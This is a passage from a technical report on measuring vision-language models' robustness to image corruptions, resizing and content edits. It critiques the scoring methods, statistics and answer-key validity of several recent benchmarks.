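| Gaussian noise, σ | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
| JPEG quality | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 80, 50, 20 | 70, 30, 10 |
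| Pixelation, scale | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | not used |
| Contrast, share kept | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | not used |

The strongest noise and compression in Saxena and colleagues' benchmark each fall between the two weakest levels of ImageNet-C. VLMs that withstand "severe" noise or compression in their benchmark have therefore withstood fairly mild damage by ImageNet-C's standard. The same name can also refer to opposite operations, since "brightness" makes images lighter in ImageNet-C but darker in Saxena and colleagues' suite, which has a separate "brightness_up" corruption.

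### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is the same whichever model receives the image. An attacker designs an adversarial perturbation against a particular model, searching for a small change that makes it fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference into two formulas, where f(x) is the model's answer for image x and y is the correct one:

Corruption robustness = E_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

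Adversarial robustness = min_{‖δ‖ < b} P( f(x + δ) = y )

One measure of robustness is average accuracy over a set C of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in practice. Another is accuracy under the worst change δ whose size stays below a small budget b. Two standard attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases the model's error, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller steps and keeps the total change within the budget.

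Corruption tests are a better guide to everyday reliability than attacks. A successful attack shows that a harmful change exists, but a camera or scanner might never produce that change. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a stronger one may succeed, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks often defeat new defences quickly. Attacks matter most when someone has a reason to fool the model.

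Neither adversarial changes nor corruptions directly show that a model reads the image as a person would. If a tiny adversarial change alters the answer, the pixels influence the model, but it may be responding to patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial changes do have the advantage that a strict enough size limit usually keeps the right answer the same, while corruptions have no such limit.

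Papers do not always label perturbations accurately. Kang and colleagues call their noise, compression and patch dropout "adversarial", but they did not optimise any of them against a model, so their results do not measure resistance to attack.

### When the damage changes the right answer

Some perturbations make the answer key wrong. A horizontal flip moves a cup from the left of a plate to the right and mirrors printed words. Inverting the colours turns a white dog black, so a model that correctly answers "black" is marked wrong. If a flip changes the true answer to 7% of a benchmark's questions, a perfect model will lose 7 percentage points.

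Perturbations that change the right answer are a real concern for published results. Saxena and colleagues found that vertical flips and colour inversion each lowered accuracy on MMBench by about ten points, and they conclude that trivial transformations can cause catastrophic failures. They report no check that the original answers were still right. Averaged over all perturbations, image style was one of the question categories that lost the most accuracy, and pixelating or inverting a picture could well change the correct answer to a question about its style. Model errors surely account for some of the loss, but we can't tell how much without a check.

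Geometric damage causes subtler errors. Shearing a diagram by 25 degrees turns a drawn right angle into one of about 65 degrees, but a number printed beside it stays the same. Elastic distortion can move the top of a bar relative to the axis. If the axis spans 175 pixels, a two-pixel shift is more than one unit, so bar B may stand at 51 or 53 in the distorted chart.

In other cases, the answer key is still correct, but the answer can no longer be found in the damaged image. If the damage makes 20% of four-option questions unanswerable, a model that reads everything still visible and guesses the rest will score 85% on average, and the 15 points it loses don't indicate weak vision. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe the 20 corruptions in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* as preserving the meaning of the task, but one of them removes the image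 completely. That condition is a no-image baseline and does not belong in an average of corruption scores.

### Checking that the answer survives

The cheapest check is to exclude questions by type before running any model. An evaluator can label each question by what it depends on, such as colour, direction, written text, counting or exact measurement, and drop the combinations that cannot work:

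- flips with questions about direction or reading text;
- inversion, hue shifts and greyscale with questions about colour, including charts that need a colour legend;
- shear and elastic distortion with questions about angles, lengths or exact values;
- occlusion with counting, unless the mask misses every object to be counted.

When a perturbation changes the right answer, correcting the answer key is sometimes better than dropping the question. After a horizontal flip, for example, changing the answer from "left" to "right" keeps the question usable, as long as it doesn't depend on text in the image.

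For the remaining items, people should answer the questions from the damaged images. They shouldn't have seen the clean versions, because someone who remembers a 52 on the chart can report it even when the number is too smeared to read. A second group should answer from the clean images, to show how often people make mistakes without the damage. Both groups need a "cannot tell" option, or guesses will make unreadable images seem readable. An item passes if most people who see the damaged version still give the original answer.

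Checking every image by hand is rarely practical. Saxena and colleagues' 133 versions of each of 869 MMBench questions come to more than 115,000 images. Checking 50 questions for each of the 49 kinds of damage, at the strongest setting only, takes 2,450 answers per round. If people check 100 randomly chosen items and find none whose right answer has changed or been lost, the true share of such items is probably below 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Where the strongest setting fails, the evaluator can try the next weaker one.

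Researchers can check every item in a smaller set, and doing so can remove many of them. Sun and colleagues had experts inspect every image to which they had added a distracting detail, and kept 506 items from 800 source questions. Kang and colleagues checked a fifth of their reworded questions by hand and rejected an average of 8% of those, but they describe no such check for their damaged images. Those images were missing 30% of their patches, so they needed checking at least as much as the questions did.

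The evaluator can also give the model a "cannot tell" option. Some models choose it even for clear images, so it should appear in the clean run as well, and the evaluator should count these replies separately from wrong answers. "Cannot tell" is the right response for items that people could not answer. Those items are useful as a separate test of whether the model gives that response, but they should not count towards the loss of accuracy.

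### Image size, random seeds and severity

Resizing an image before the model processes it can undo part of the perturbation. Suppose an evaluator adds noise with σ = 0.2 to a chart 2,048 pixels wide, and the provider then shrinks it to 512 pixels by averaging. Each new pixel is the mean of 16 old ones, so the noise falls to σ = 0.05, and a four-pixel blur shrinks to one pixel. A model that receives the full-size image gets a much stronger perturbation at the same nominal setting. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) uses a ready-made small version of ImageNet-C instead of shrinking the original, since shrinking might have altered the corruptions.

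Whether to damage an image before or after resizing it depends on the question being tested. Camera noise and blur occur before any resizing, so a test of how a product handles bad photographs should damage the original, as Kang and colleagues did. To compare models under equal damage, it is better to shrink the image first to a size that every model accepts unchanged, and then damage it.

Settings do not carry over between image sizes. The YAMLE code uses weaker noise for small images, and the ready-made PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* is designed for 224×224-pixel images, about a ninth as wide as that chart. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier paper on ImageNet-C, reports that results on corrupted 32×32 images do not predict results on larger ones.

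Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images also contain slight compression damage. Saving every image in a lossless format such as PNG avoids this. The clean images should also go through the same steps as the perturbed ones, except for the perturbation itself.

Random damage needs a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that every model receives exactly the same images. Saxena and colleagues compute the seed for image number i as

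s_i = (1234 × 1,000,003 + i) mod 2³²

This gives each image its own noise or mask position and lets others reproduce it. A fixed seed makes a draw repeatable, but it is still one draw, and another mask position might cover a different object. Fixed seeds therefore don't justify their claim that irregular results reflect true model behaviour and not sampling variance. Repeating the test with several seeds and reporting the spread is worthwhile, especially for occlusion and patch dropout. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, uses five seeds for its noise tests.

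Severity is harder to measure. Saxena and colleagues ordered their levels by how bad the images look, which is simple but makes it hard to compare different kinds of damage. The usual measure of pixel change, L2 distance, does not solve this problem. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between the pixel values of the original and perturbed images. In *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023), the strongest noise had an average distance of 58.8, compared with 99.3 in ImageNet-C, yet it reduced the accuracy of every tested classifier more. For blur, the distances were 25.6 and 79.8, with the same result. L2 distance is even more misleading for a flip, which changes nearly every pixel value but loses no information.

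Human accuracy is a more useful scale for VLM tests, because it measures how much of the needed evidence is still readable. The evaluator could define "mild" as damage that leaves people's accuracy unchanged and "severe" as damage that lowers it by, say, ten points. The top severity level is often too strong to be useful. SwordBench leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because it often hides the object the model is supposed to recognise.

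### Synthetic and real damage

Even when a perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, a model's performance on artificially damaged images may not predict how it handles real damage. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) gives an example from camera tracking, where software works out a vehicle's route from its video. The paper compared two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, on the same drive under different kinds of artificial damage. With simple image changes such as blur, noise and contrast, DPVO had the smaller position error in 30 of 43 comparisons. DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 comparisons with effects that take account of the scene's depth or physics, such as fog that thickens with distance, and in 14 of 15 with combined effects, such as rain plus changed contrast.

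Thomas and colleagues then compared the combined effects with real recordings. DROID-SLAM did better than DPVO by 18.0 metres in artificial rain and by 16.4 in real rain. It also did better in both artificial fog and a real winter drive. For evening conditions, artificial changes to brightness and contrast favoured DROID-SLAM by 5.5 metres, but a real evening drive favoured DPVO by 10.9. They point out that a global change in brightness leaves out headlights, automatic exposure and camera noise.

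The study tested only three real conditions, with one run each, and recorded them on different routes from the artificial tests, so the route could explain part of the evening reversal. The programs were also trackers, in which small errors build up over a drive, while a VLM usually answers one question about one picture. For ordinary image classification, results on artificial blur do correlate with results on naturally blurry photographs. Still, the study gives good reason not to choose between two VLMs for use at night based on how they perform on artificially darkened images.

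More realistic simulation can help. In *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate indoors, each corruption imitates a documented camera failure, and low light is simulated with localised light sources and sensor noise instead of uniform darkening. For charts and documents, an evaluator can easily produce real damage by printing the pages and photographing them with a phone in poor light, at an angle or slightly out of focus. The questions and answers stay the same, and each photograph has a clean original to compare it with. If the models rank in the same order on a few hundred such photographs as they do on the artificial corruptions, the larger artificial test is probably a reasonable guide for photographed charts and documents.

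## Measuring the loss of accuracy, and what corruption tests have found

Once the evaluator knows that the correct answers still hold for the perturbed images, they run each model on those images and compare its accuracy with two earlier runs, one on clean images and one without images. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly with clean images, 42% without images and 60% with heavily blurred images. Researchers calculate several different scores from these three numbers, and the choice of score can change which model looks robust.

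### From three accuracies to a score

The accuracy drop under perturbation c at severity s is

Δ_{c,s} = Acc_clean − Acc_{c,s}

Here it is 30 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the images contributed in the first place, so Saxena and colleagues divide the drop by the visual gain, VG, and call the result relative corruption error:

RCE_{c,s} = Δ_{c,s} / VG × 100%

The visual gain is 90 − 42 = 48 points. The blur removes 30 of those points, so the relative error is 30/48, or 62.5%. At a relative error of 100%, the model is as accurate with damaged images as with no images, and above 100% it is less accurate.

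Mean corruption error (mCE), which comes from ImageNet-C, compares a model with a reference model. With E = 1 − Acc as the error rate,

CE_c = Σ_s E_{c,s}(model) / Σ_s E_{c,s}(reference)

and mCE is the average of CE_c over all kinds of corruption. If the reference model gets half of the blurred questions wrong and the example model 40%, CE is 80%. The division keeps a few very hard corruptions from dominating the average, but it leaves in the errors that each model makes on clean images. In Saxena and colleagues' MMBench results, Qwen3-VL-30B has an mCE of 62.9% against Gemma 3 12B. On clean images, it already makes 9.3% errors to Gemma's 14.7%, a ratio of 63%. For every model they compared, mCE lies within about seven points of that clean ratio, so the ranking mostly repeats clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version that subtracts each model's clean error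 first, which is the better choice for asking what the damage costs.

Averages can hide a rare but large failure. The worst-case drop is the largest Δ in any setting. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which the model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy:

severe-failure rate = (number of settings with Δ > 0.1 × Acc_clean) / (number of settings)

For the example model, the threshold is 9 points, so the blur counts as a severe failure.

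Flip rates follow individual questions. Flip⁺ is the share that the model gets right on the clean image and wrong on the damaged one, Flip⁻ is the share that goes the other way, and

Δ = Flip⁺ − Flip⁻

A 30-point drop in accuracy could mean that 30% of the answers changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or that 35% changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Researchers should state whether a flip rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model first got right. For Qwen3-VL-8B under the strongest "upsample" setting, Saxena and colleagues give a flip rate of 32.4% in one place and 36.3% in another, which is roughly the difference that these two denominators would produce.

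### What VLM-RobustBench found

VLM-RobustBench applies its 133 settings to 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a random fifth of each benchmark sampled to keep its mix of subjects. Saxena and colleagues tested eleven open models from four families. The main comparison covers the nine that answered with only an option letter. They tested the other two, which write out long reasoning, separately. The table gives the MMBench results, with average drops calculated for this report from the published relative errors and visual gains.

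| Model | Clean accuracy | Average drop (points) | Worst-case drop (points) | Severe-failure rate | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 26.3 | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.5 | 30.2 | 5.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 29.4 | 3.8% | 62.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 30.5 | 9.8% | 98.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 3.3 | 31.7 | 8.3% | 81.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 | 29.4 | 9.0% | 92.0% |
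| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 2.4 | 33.1 | 4.5% | 79.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 33.9 | 4.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3% | 2.8 | 32.1 | 8.3% | 100% (reference) |

Most corruptions had little effect on accuracy, and a handful of operations caused the large losses. At the lowest severity, between 64% and 91% of the corruptions lowered a model's accuracy by at most one point. Even the strongest JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than a point on average. The strongest upsampling caused the largest loss for all nine models, 26 to 34 points, though it may have cropped away most of the scene. The strongest elastic distortion lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points.

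Saxena and colleagues lead with the finding that mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered it by 1.6. (Their breakdown by model family gives a 4.0-point drop from darkening for the Qwen models, which is hard to reconcile with that average but is still well below the drop from blur.) They suspect, but did not test, that glass blur does more harm because it scrambles pixels within a patch, so the encoder receives patterns unlike those it learned, whereas darkening and compression preserve the local arrangement of pixels.

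They conclude that the severity of the damage is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's accuracy. Their comparison of blur with darkening is weak evidence for this, because "low" blur and "high" darkening are not measured on the same scale. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) provide better evidence in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, a study of questions about text in images (OCR stands for optical character recognition). In a pilot test, they adjusted 18 kinds of damage until each changed the picture equally according to LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. Six models then lost an average of 44.5% of their clean accuracy on 100 questions with glass blur, compared with 11.9% with Gaussian noise, 5.8% with darkening and 4.0% with fog. Kinds of damage that change a picture equally by this measure can clearly differ in how much they lower accuracy, but glass blur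 also makes letters harder for people to read, and LPIPS does not measure legibility.

Saxena and colleagues also counted how often a weaker level of a corruption did more harm than a stronger one. This happened for 30.2% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these reversals are probably noise, because the count includes differences of a single question and most mild corruptions lowered accuracy by a point or less. If severity had no effect, three levels would come out in the wrong order 83% of the time. Chance can't explain the results for glass blur, however. The InternVL models lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1 points as its severity rose, and the Qwen models show the same pattern. The way the blur was programmed may be the cause.

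For the version of the study accepted at ICML 2026, Saxena and colleagues expanded the set to 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The main accuracy losses were still about 8 points for mild glass blur and up to 34 for the worst operation.

### Separating real losses from chance

An accuracy a measured on n questions has a standard error of

SE = √( a(1 − a) / n )

For the average MMMU-Pro accuracy of 36% on 532 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. The true standard error may be larger, because the test may have used fewer questions. Saxena and colleagues report 31.5% for Qwen3-VL-4B, which is impossible with 532 questions, since 167 correct answers give 31.4% and 168 give 31.6%. All nine reported accuracies are possible with 324 questions, which would make the standard error 2.7 points.

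Fixed seeds do not remove this error, since another random fifth of MMMU-Pro would still give different numbers.

Drops are easier to measure than accuracies, because the model answers the same questions both times and much of the luck of the draw cancels. The standard error of a drop is

SE_Δ = √( (Flip⁺ + Flip⁻ − Δ²) / n )

McNemar's test uses the same idea to decide whether a drop is real. It ignores every question whose result stayed the same. If the damage made no difference, each remaining question would be as likely to have been lost as gained, like the toss of a coin. With b questions lost and c gained, the statistic is

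χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When b + c is small, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

This test can be applied to one of the paper's oddest findings, that Qwen3-VL-4B has an average relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues take this to mean that damaging the images improved the model's performance. But its visual gain is only 7.1 points, so the average gain in accuracy is about 0.5 points, or two or three questions. Its flip rates average 2.4% lost and 2.8% gained, which on 532 questions is about 13 lost and 15 gained. The test statistic is 4/28, or 0.14, and a split at least this uneven would occur 85% of the time if the damage had no effect. With 324 questions, the evidence is even weaker.

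Accuracy rose in 74% of the 133 settings, but this is weaker evidence of a real improvement than it seems, because all 133 comparisons use the same clean run. If the model happened to get a few borderline questions wrong in that run, nearly every harmless perturbation will appear to help. To test the average change in accuracy, the evaluator can resample the questions with replacement a few thousand times, recalculate the average over all settings each time, and check whether the middle 95% of the results excludes zero.

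Under mild glass blur on MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B missed about 92 questions that it had answered correctly on the clean images, and correctly answered 20 that it had missed. This gives a χ² of 46, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. The 95% interval for its 8.3-point drop in accuracy runs from about 6 to 10.6 points. This is enough to show that the blur does harm, but not to rank the model behind Molmo2-4B, which dropped 7.4 points.

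Measures of extreme failure need more care because a worst-case drop, as the largest of 133 noisy numbers, tends to be too high. If each drop has a standard error of one point, a model that no perturbation affected would still show a worst case of two or three points. This bias hardly matters for losses of 30 points on MMBench, but it does for Molmo2's worst case of 5.6 points on MMMU-Pro.

The severe-failure rate has a different problem, because its threshold changes with clean accuracy. For Gemma 3 12B, a severe failure is a loss of 8.5 points on MMBench but only 3.3 on MMMU-Pro. The model's severe-failure rate is 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, although its average drop is about the same on both (2.8 and 2.6 points).

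A strong label can also depend on a very small difference. Two settings lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 7.4 points, slightly more than its whole visual gain of 7.1, and Saxena and colleagues call these corruptions "truly adversarial". On 324 questions, the difference is one question, 24 against 23.

### Why a small loss can mean that the image was little used

Damaging an image can lower accuracy by no more than the image contributed, unless the damage misleads the model. Images contributed an average of 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A corruption that makes every image useless should therefore lower accuracy about four times as much on MMBench as on MMMU-Pro, even if the models depend on images in the same way whenever they use them.

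The table compares the two benchmarks for four perturbations. The last two columns divide the average drop by the average visual gain.

| Perturbation | Drop, MMBench (points) | Drop, MMMU-Pro (points) | Share of visual gain lost, MMBench | Share of visual gain lost, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 | 17% | 46% |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 | 22% | 35% |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 | 15% | 30% |
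| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 | 22% | 12% |

Saxena and colleagues conclude from the flips that spatial changes harm perception far more than reasoning. This holds when the loss is measured in points of accuracy, but as a share of the accuracy that the images contributed, the loss from flips was larger on MMMU-Pro, the reasoning benchmark. Only colour inversion did less harm on MMMU-Pro by both measures, which makes sense if diagrams and formulas depend less on colour. Flips and inversion can also change the correct answer, so part of each loss is not due to model error.

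The shares on MMMU-Pro are rough, because an error of 2 points in a drop becomes an error of 17 percentage points in the share when divided by a visual gain of 11.9. An evaluator can avoid the division by comparing the model's accuracy on clean and damaged images, using only the questions it gets wrong without the image. If the model still answers many of these correctly when the image is damaged, it is probably still reading the image, which steady accuracy over the whole benchmark doesn't show.

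### Text, charts and image size

Image damage lowers accuracy more on charts and tables than on ordinary documents. For their main test, Cheng and colleagues collected 812 questions, 482 about documents, receipts, handwriting, street scenes and similar material, and 330 about charts, tables and geometric figures. They tested 18 systems with three levels each of five kinds of damage: glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow, and a colour shift that moves the red, green and blue layers apart by three to five pixels. They left out pixelation, the most harmful kind in the pilot, because it made letters unreadable.

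Their main measures are ratios. Average retention is accuracy under damage divided by clean accuracy, averaged over the 15 conditions, counting any value above 1 as 1. Worst-case retention is the same ratio for the most harmful condition. Their overall index is the cube root of the product of clean accuracy, average retention and worst-case retention, so a low value on any of the three lowers it.

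Worst-case retention averaged 82.6% on the document questions and 67.6% on the charts, tables and figures. Colour shift was a main cause of the losses, and at its strongest level several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on the charts and figures. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which had the best clean accuracy on that material, fell from 78.2% to about 49% in its worst condition, while Gemini 3 Flash fell only from 71.5% to about 62%. The settings are fixed in pixels, so they damage small images more than large ones. If the chart images were smaller, this may explain some of the gap between charts and documents.

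Retention compares accuracy with zero instead of with the no-image baseline, so a model that ignores the image has 100% retention. Relative corruption error avoids this flaw. A weak system can also have high retention. The system with the highest average retention on the charts and figures, 98.2%, uses a program to extract the text from the image and passes it to GPT-5.1. It got only 26.4% right on clean images, compared with 49.7% for GPT-5.1 when it received the images directly.

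Cheng and colleagues' choice of damage may also have affected the ranking. They picked kinds that did a lot of harm in the pilot and separated the models well. The pilot included GPT-5.2 and several Qwen and InternVL models, but not the Gemini models, which ranked highest. The test may therefore concentrate on the weaknesses of the models in the pilot.

A small further test suggests that evaluators can't predict the combined effect of different kinds of damage by adding up their separate effects. Pixelation and snow together lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on the document questions by 12.7 points, 1.9 times the sum of the drops each caused alone. Several other pairs caused a smaller drop than the sum of their separate drops.

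Shrinking is the most common way images are damaged, because providers do it automatically. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,200 questions, with the longer side of the image at 12 sizes from 112 to 1,344 pixels. The models are now old, but the pattern is informative. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 42.0% at 112 pixels to 58.4% at 560, then by only one more point up to 1,344. The gain depended heavily on the type of question. On a straight line fitted to the results of all models, accuracy rises by about 2 points between the smallest and largest sizes for general questions about a scene, and by about 46 points for reading text.

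Li and colleagues conclude that current models lack robustness to image size, but one of their main measures counts learning from extra detail as a fault. It adds up the absolute changes in accuracy from each size to the next:

ACE = Σ_i | Acc_{i+1} − Acc_i |

MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved at every step or stayed level, from 36.3% to 58.5%, and still scored 0.222 for "error", which is exactly its total improvement. Qwen2.5-VL has the worst score, 0.299, but 0.237 of that is its net improvement. Its actual falls in accuracy add up to only 3.1 points over 11 steps, which could easily be chance. (Dividing ACE by average accuracy gives what they call relative continuous error. It has the same initials as relative corruption error but is a different measure.)

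They also separated the effect of lost detail from the effect of having fewer image tokens. Padding 448-pixel images to 672 pixels with a blank margin, which adds image tokens but no information, raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.0%. Sharpening and enlarging the 448-pixel images to 896 pixels with an image-restoration model gave 55.8%, and the original 896-pixel images gave 59.8%. The gain from the margin is only about 22 questions out of 1,200, so a paired test would be needed to confirm it, but the larger gain from real detail is expected.

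### Composite scores and what they hide

Some researchers combine accuracy with other signs of trouble. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in chemistry and mathematics, using blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping at four levels each. Their Robustness Corruption Index is the plain average of four quantities:

RCI = ¼ (D_acc + D_cal + D_ent + D_fail)

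D_acc is the share of clean accuracy lost. D_cal is the change in how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and the index omits it for models that don't state their confidence. D_ent is the fall in the variety of answers, which reveals when a model starts choosing the same letter every time. D_fail is a weighted count of the types of error among questions the model answered correctly before the damage and incorrectly after it. A second index covers images cut away step by step from one side. It drops the confidence term and adds one term for sudden falls between steps and another for the size of the cut, which is the same for every model.

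On the chemistry part of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the stronger models lost little accuracy when the images were corrupted. Averaged over the corruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 87.2% to 84.2%, InternVL2.5-8B from 85.1% to 84.0% and GPT-4.1 from 85.1% to 80.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 58.5% to 43.6%. The test used only 94 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and only Claude's drop is clearly larger than that.

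The second chemistry set, from an Indian entrance examination, is too hard for these models to give informative results. No model answered more than 10 of the 46 questions (21.7%) correctly on clean images, and five of the seven scored higher on damaged images. ChemVLM-8B rose from 15.2% to 18.8% but still has an RCI of 0.25, which would suggest a loss. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on clean images but 13.6% when part of each image had been cut away. Rehman and Shafique reject a fault in their software because repeated runs with the same prompts and answer-reading code gave the same result, but a fault in that code would also have recurred. Calculating D_acc for Claude also requires dividing by its clean accuracy of zero, so its published RCI of 0.298 has no clear meaning.

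The mathematics results are more informative and are based on about 540 multiple-choice questions from MathVista. GPT-4.1 got 60.2% right with the full image, 58.2% on average with ordinary damage and 59.7% with parts cut away. InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy also fell only slightly with ordinary damage, from 71.9% to 69.4%, but cutting reduced it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 may have lost so little because it didn't need the picture, since the cuts remove up to 80% of the image in Rehman and Shafique's worked example. A no-image baseline would show whether this or greater robustness, the usual interpretation, explains the result, but they don't report one.

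A score can go wrong more simply, by measuring consistency without accuracy. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, tested 21 models on changes that occur in any photograph: where an object is, how large it appears, which way it is turned and what surrounds it. The two basic tasks were to name an object from 90 classes and to say which of eight directions an arrow points in. They define consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the variations:

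C = 1 − √( (1/N) Σ_v (M_v − M̄)² )

M_v is the accuracy for variation v, M̄ is the average accuracy and N is the number of variations. A model that always fails gets a perfect score. LLaVA-1.6 named only 1.7% of the objects correctly across positions, close to the 1.1% expected from guessing, but scored 96.8 out of 100 for robustness, which combines consistency with measures of how stable the wording is. GPT-4o was right 31.5% of the time and scored 98.3.

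Fan and colleagues also report that models recognise things slightly better near the edge of an image than in the middle. For arrows, Qwen2-VL got 44.1% right near the edge and 39.4% in the centre. For LLaVA, accuracy fell as objects shrank and levelled off once they covered about 1% of the image. These findings are plausible, but the main results table appears to contain an error. Two unrelated models, InternVL-Mono and Llama 3.2 11B, have the same accuracy to one decimal place in all eight columns, and other rows are nearly identical. The table's figures for individual models need checking before anyone relies on them.

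### When the answers change but the accuracy does not

Accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, cropped, scaled and rotated images or wrote text on them, and counted every changed answer, including changes from one wrong option to another. When they shifted images sideways or vertically, 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's 27,944 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but about 6% of its answers changed.

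The instance flip rate is the share of altered images on which the model's answer differs from its answer on the original image. Image vulnerability is the share of original images for which at least one alteration changes the answer. For Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, the flip rate averaged 7.9% over all alterations, and image vulnerability was 37.6%.

Vulnerability grows with the number of alterations, so it means little unless the report gives that number. Here there were 24 per image. If each had an independent 7.9% chance of changing the answer, 86% of images would have been vulnerable. The observed 37.6% shows that the changes are concentrated on a minority of questions, presumably those on which the model was already undecided. A model's probabilities can reveal such questions directly. Wani and colleagues calculate the margin, which is the log-probability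 of the chosen option minus that of the runner-up:

margin = log p(first choice) − log p(second choice)

If mild damage shrinks the margin without changing the answer, slightly stronger damage may well change it.

Wani and colleagues mainly argue that a model's internal state can change a lot while its answer stays the same. They compared the model's last-layer vectors for the original and altered images, and expressed the change as a percentage of the distance between vectors for unrelated images. Shifting, cropping, scaling and rotation moved the vectors by 4–9% of that distance. Written text such as "Answer is X" moved them by 78%, almost as far as replacing the picture.

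The 78% figure needs qualification because it comes from vectors for answers that the model wrote freely, and these vectors change whenever the wording does. Wani and colleagues prefer to draw their conclusions from other measuring points. Just before the model begins its answer, with the options in the prompt, the cosine similarity between the vectors was 0.92 for written text and 0.98 or more for the geometric changes (1 means they point in the same direction). The averages also seem to include images on which the answer changed. A sentence written across a picture is new content, which a model that reads the image should register. The drift shows that the model's processing can change even when its answer doesn't, but drift alone isn't evidence of a fault.

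### Does size help?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend on the number of parameters. The table above supports this across families, since Qwen3-VL-4B lost less accuracy on average than InternVL3.5-14B. Within the InternVL and Molmo families, however, larger models lost slightly less on MMBench. The average drop fell from 3.5 points for the smallest InternVL model to 2.7 for the largest, and from 2.4 to 2.1 between the two Molmo models. The Qwen models showed no steady trend. These comparisons are tentative because each family has only two or three models.

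On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen models lost more accuracy than the small one, but they also had more to lose because they gained more from the images. Visual gain rose from 7.1 points at 4 billion parameters to 11.4 at 8 billion and 17.0 at 30 billion.

Other studies disagree about the effect of size. Fan and colleagues report that larger models of the same design are more stable, but their evidence is the table with the duplicated figures. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite for two InternVL models. In the worst condition, the 14-billion-parameter version retained 74% of its accuracy on charts and figures, and the 38-billion version retained 65%. In Wani and colleagues' tests on SEED-Bench, image vulnerability rose with size, from 47% for Gemma 3 4B to 67% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 20% for the small LLaVA-OneVision model to 26% for the large one. The small LLaVA-OneVision model, with half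 a billion parameters, had the lowest vulnerability of the eight models tested. But it answered only 33% of the questions correctly with clean images, and a model that makes little use of the image would rarely change its answers when the image changes.

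## Changing what the image shows: distractors, edits and counterfactual pictures

Evaluators add blur and noise to test whether a model can still read the evidence in an image. They can test whether its answer depends on that evidence by keeping the image sharp and changing what it shows.

### Three kinds of change

The first two examples in the table use the chart with bars at 37 and 52, whose sum is 89.

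| Change | Example | Correct response | Main score | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add something irrelevant | Print "Target for next year: 95" beside the chart | Still 89 | Accuracy lost compared with the original images | The model used the wrong evidence, especially if it answers 95 |
| Edit the decisive detail | Redraw bar B at 61 | 98 | Share of pairs (original and edit) with both answers right | If it answers 89, it missed the edit, guessed or recalled the item; any other number points to misreading or bad addition |
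| Alter a familiar thing | Add a fifth leg to a dog and ask how many legs it has | 5 | Accuracy on the altered images, and the share of answers that give the usual count | If it answers 4, its knowledge of dogs probably outweighed the picture; if it answers 6, it miscounted |

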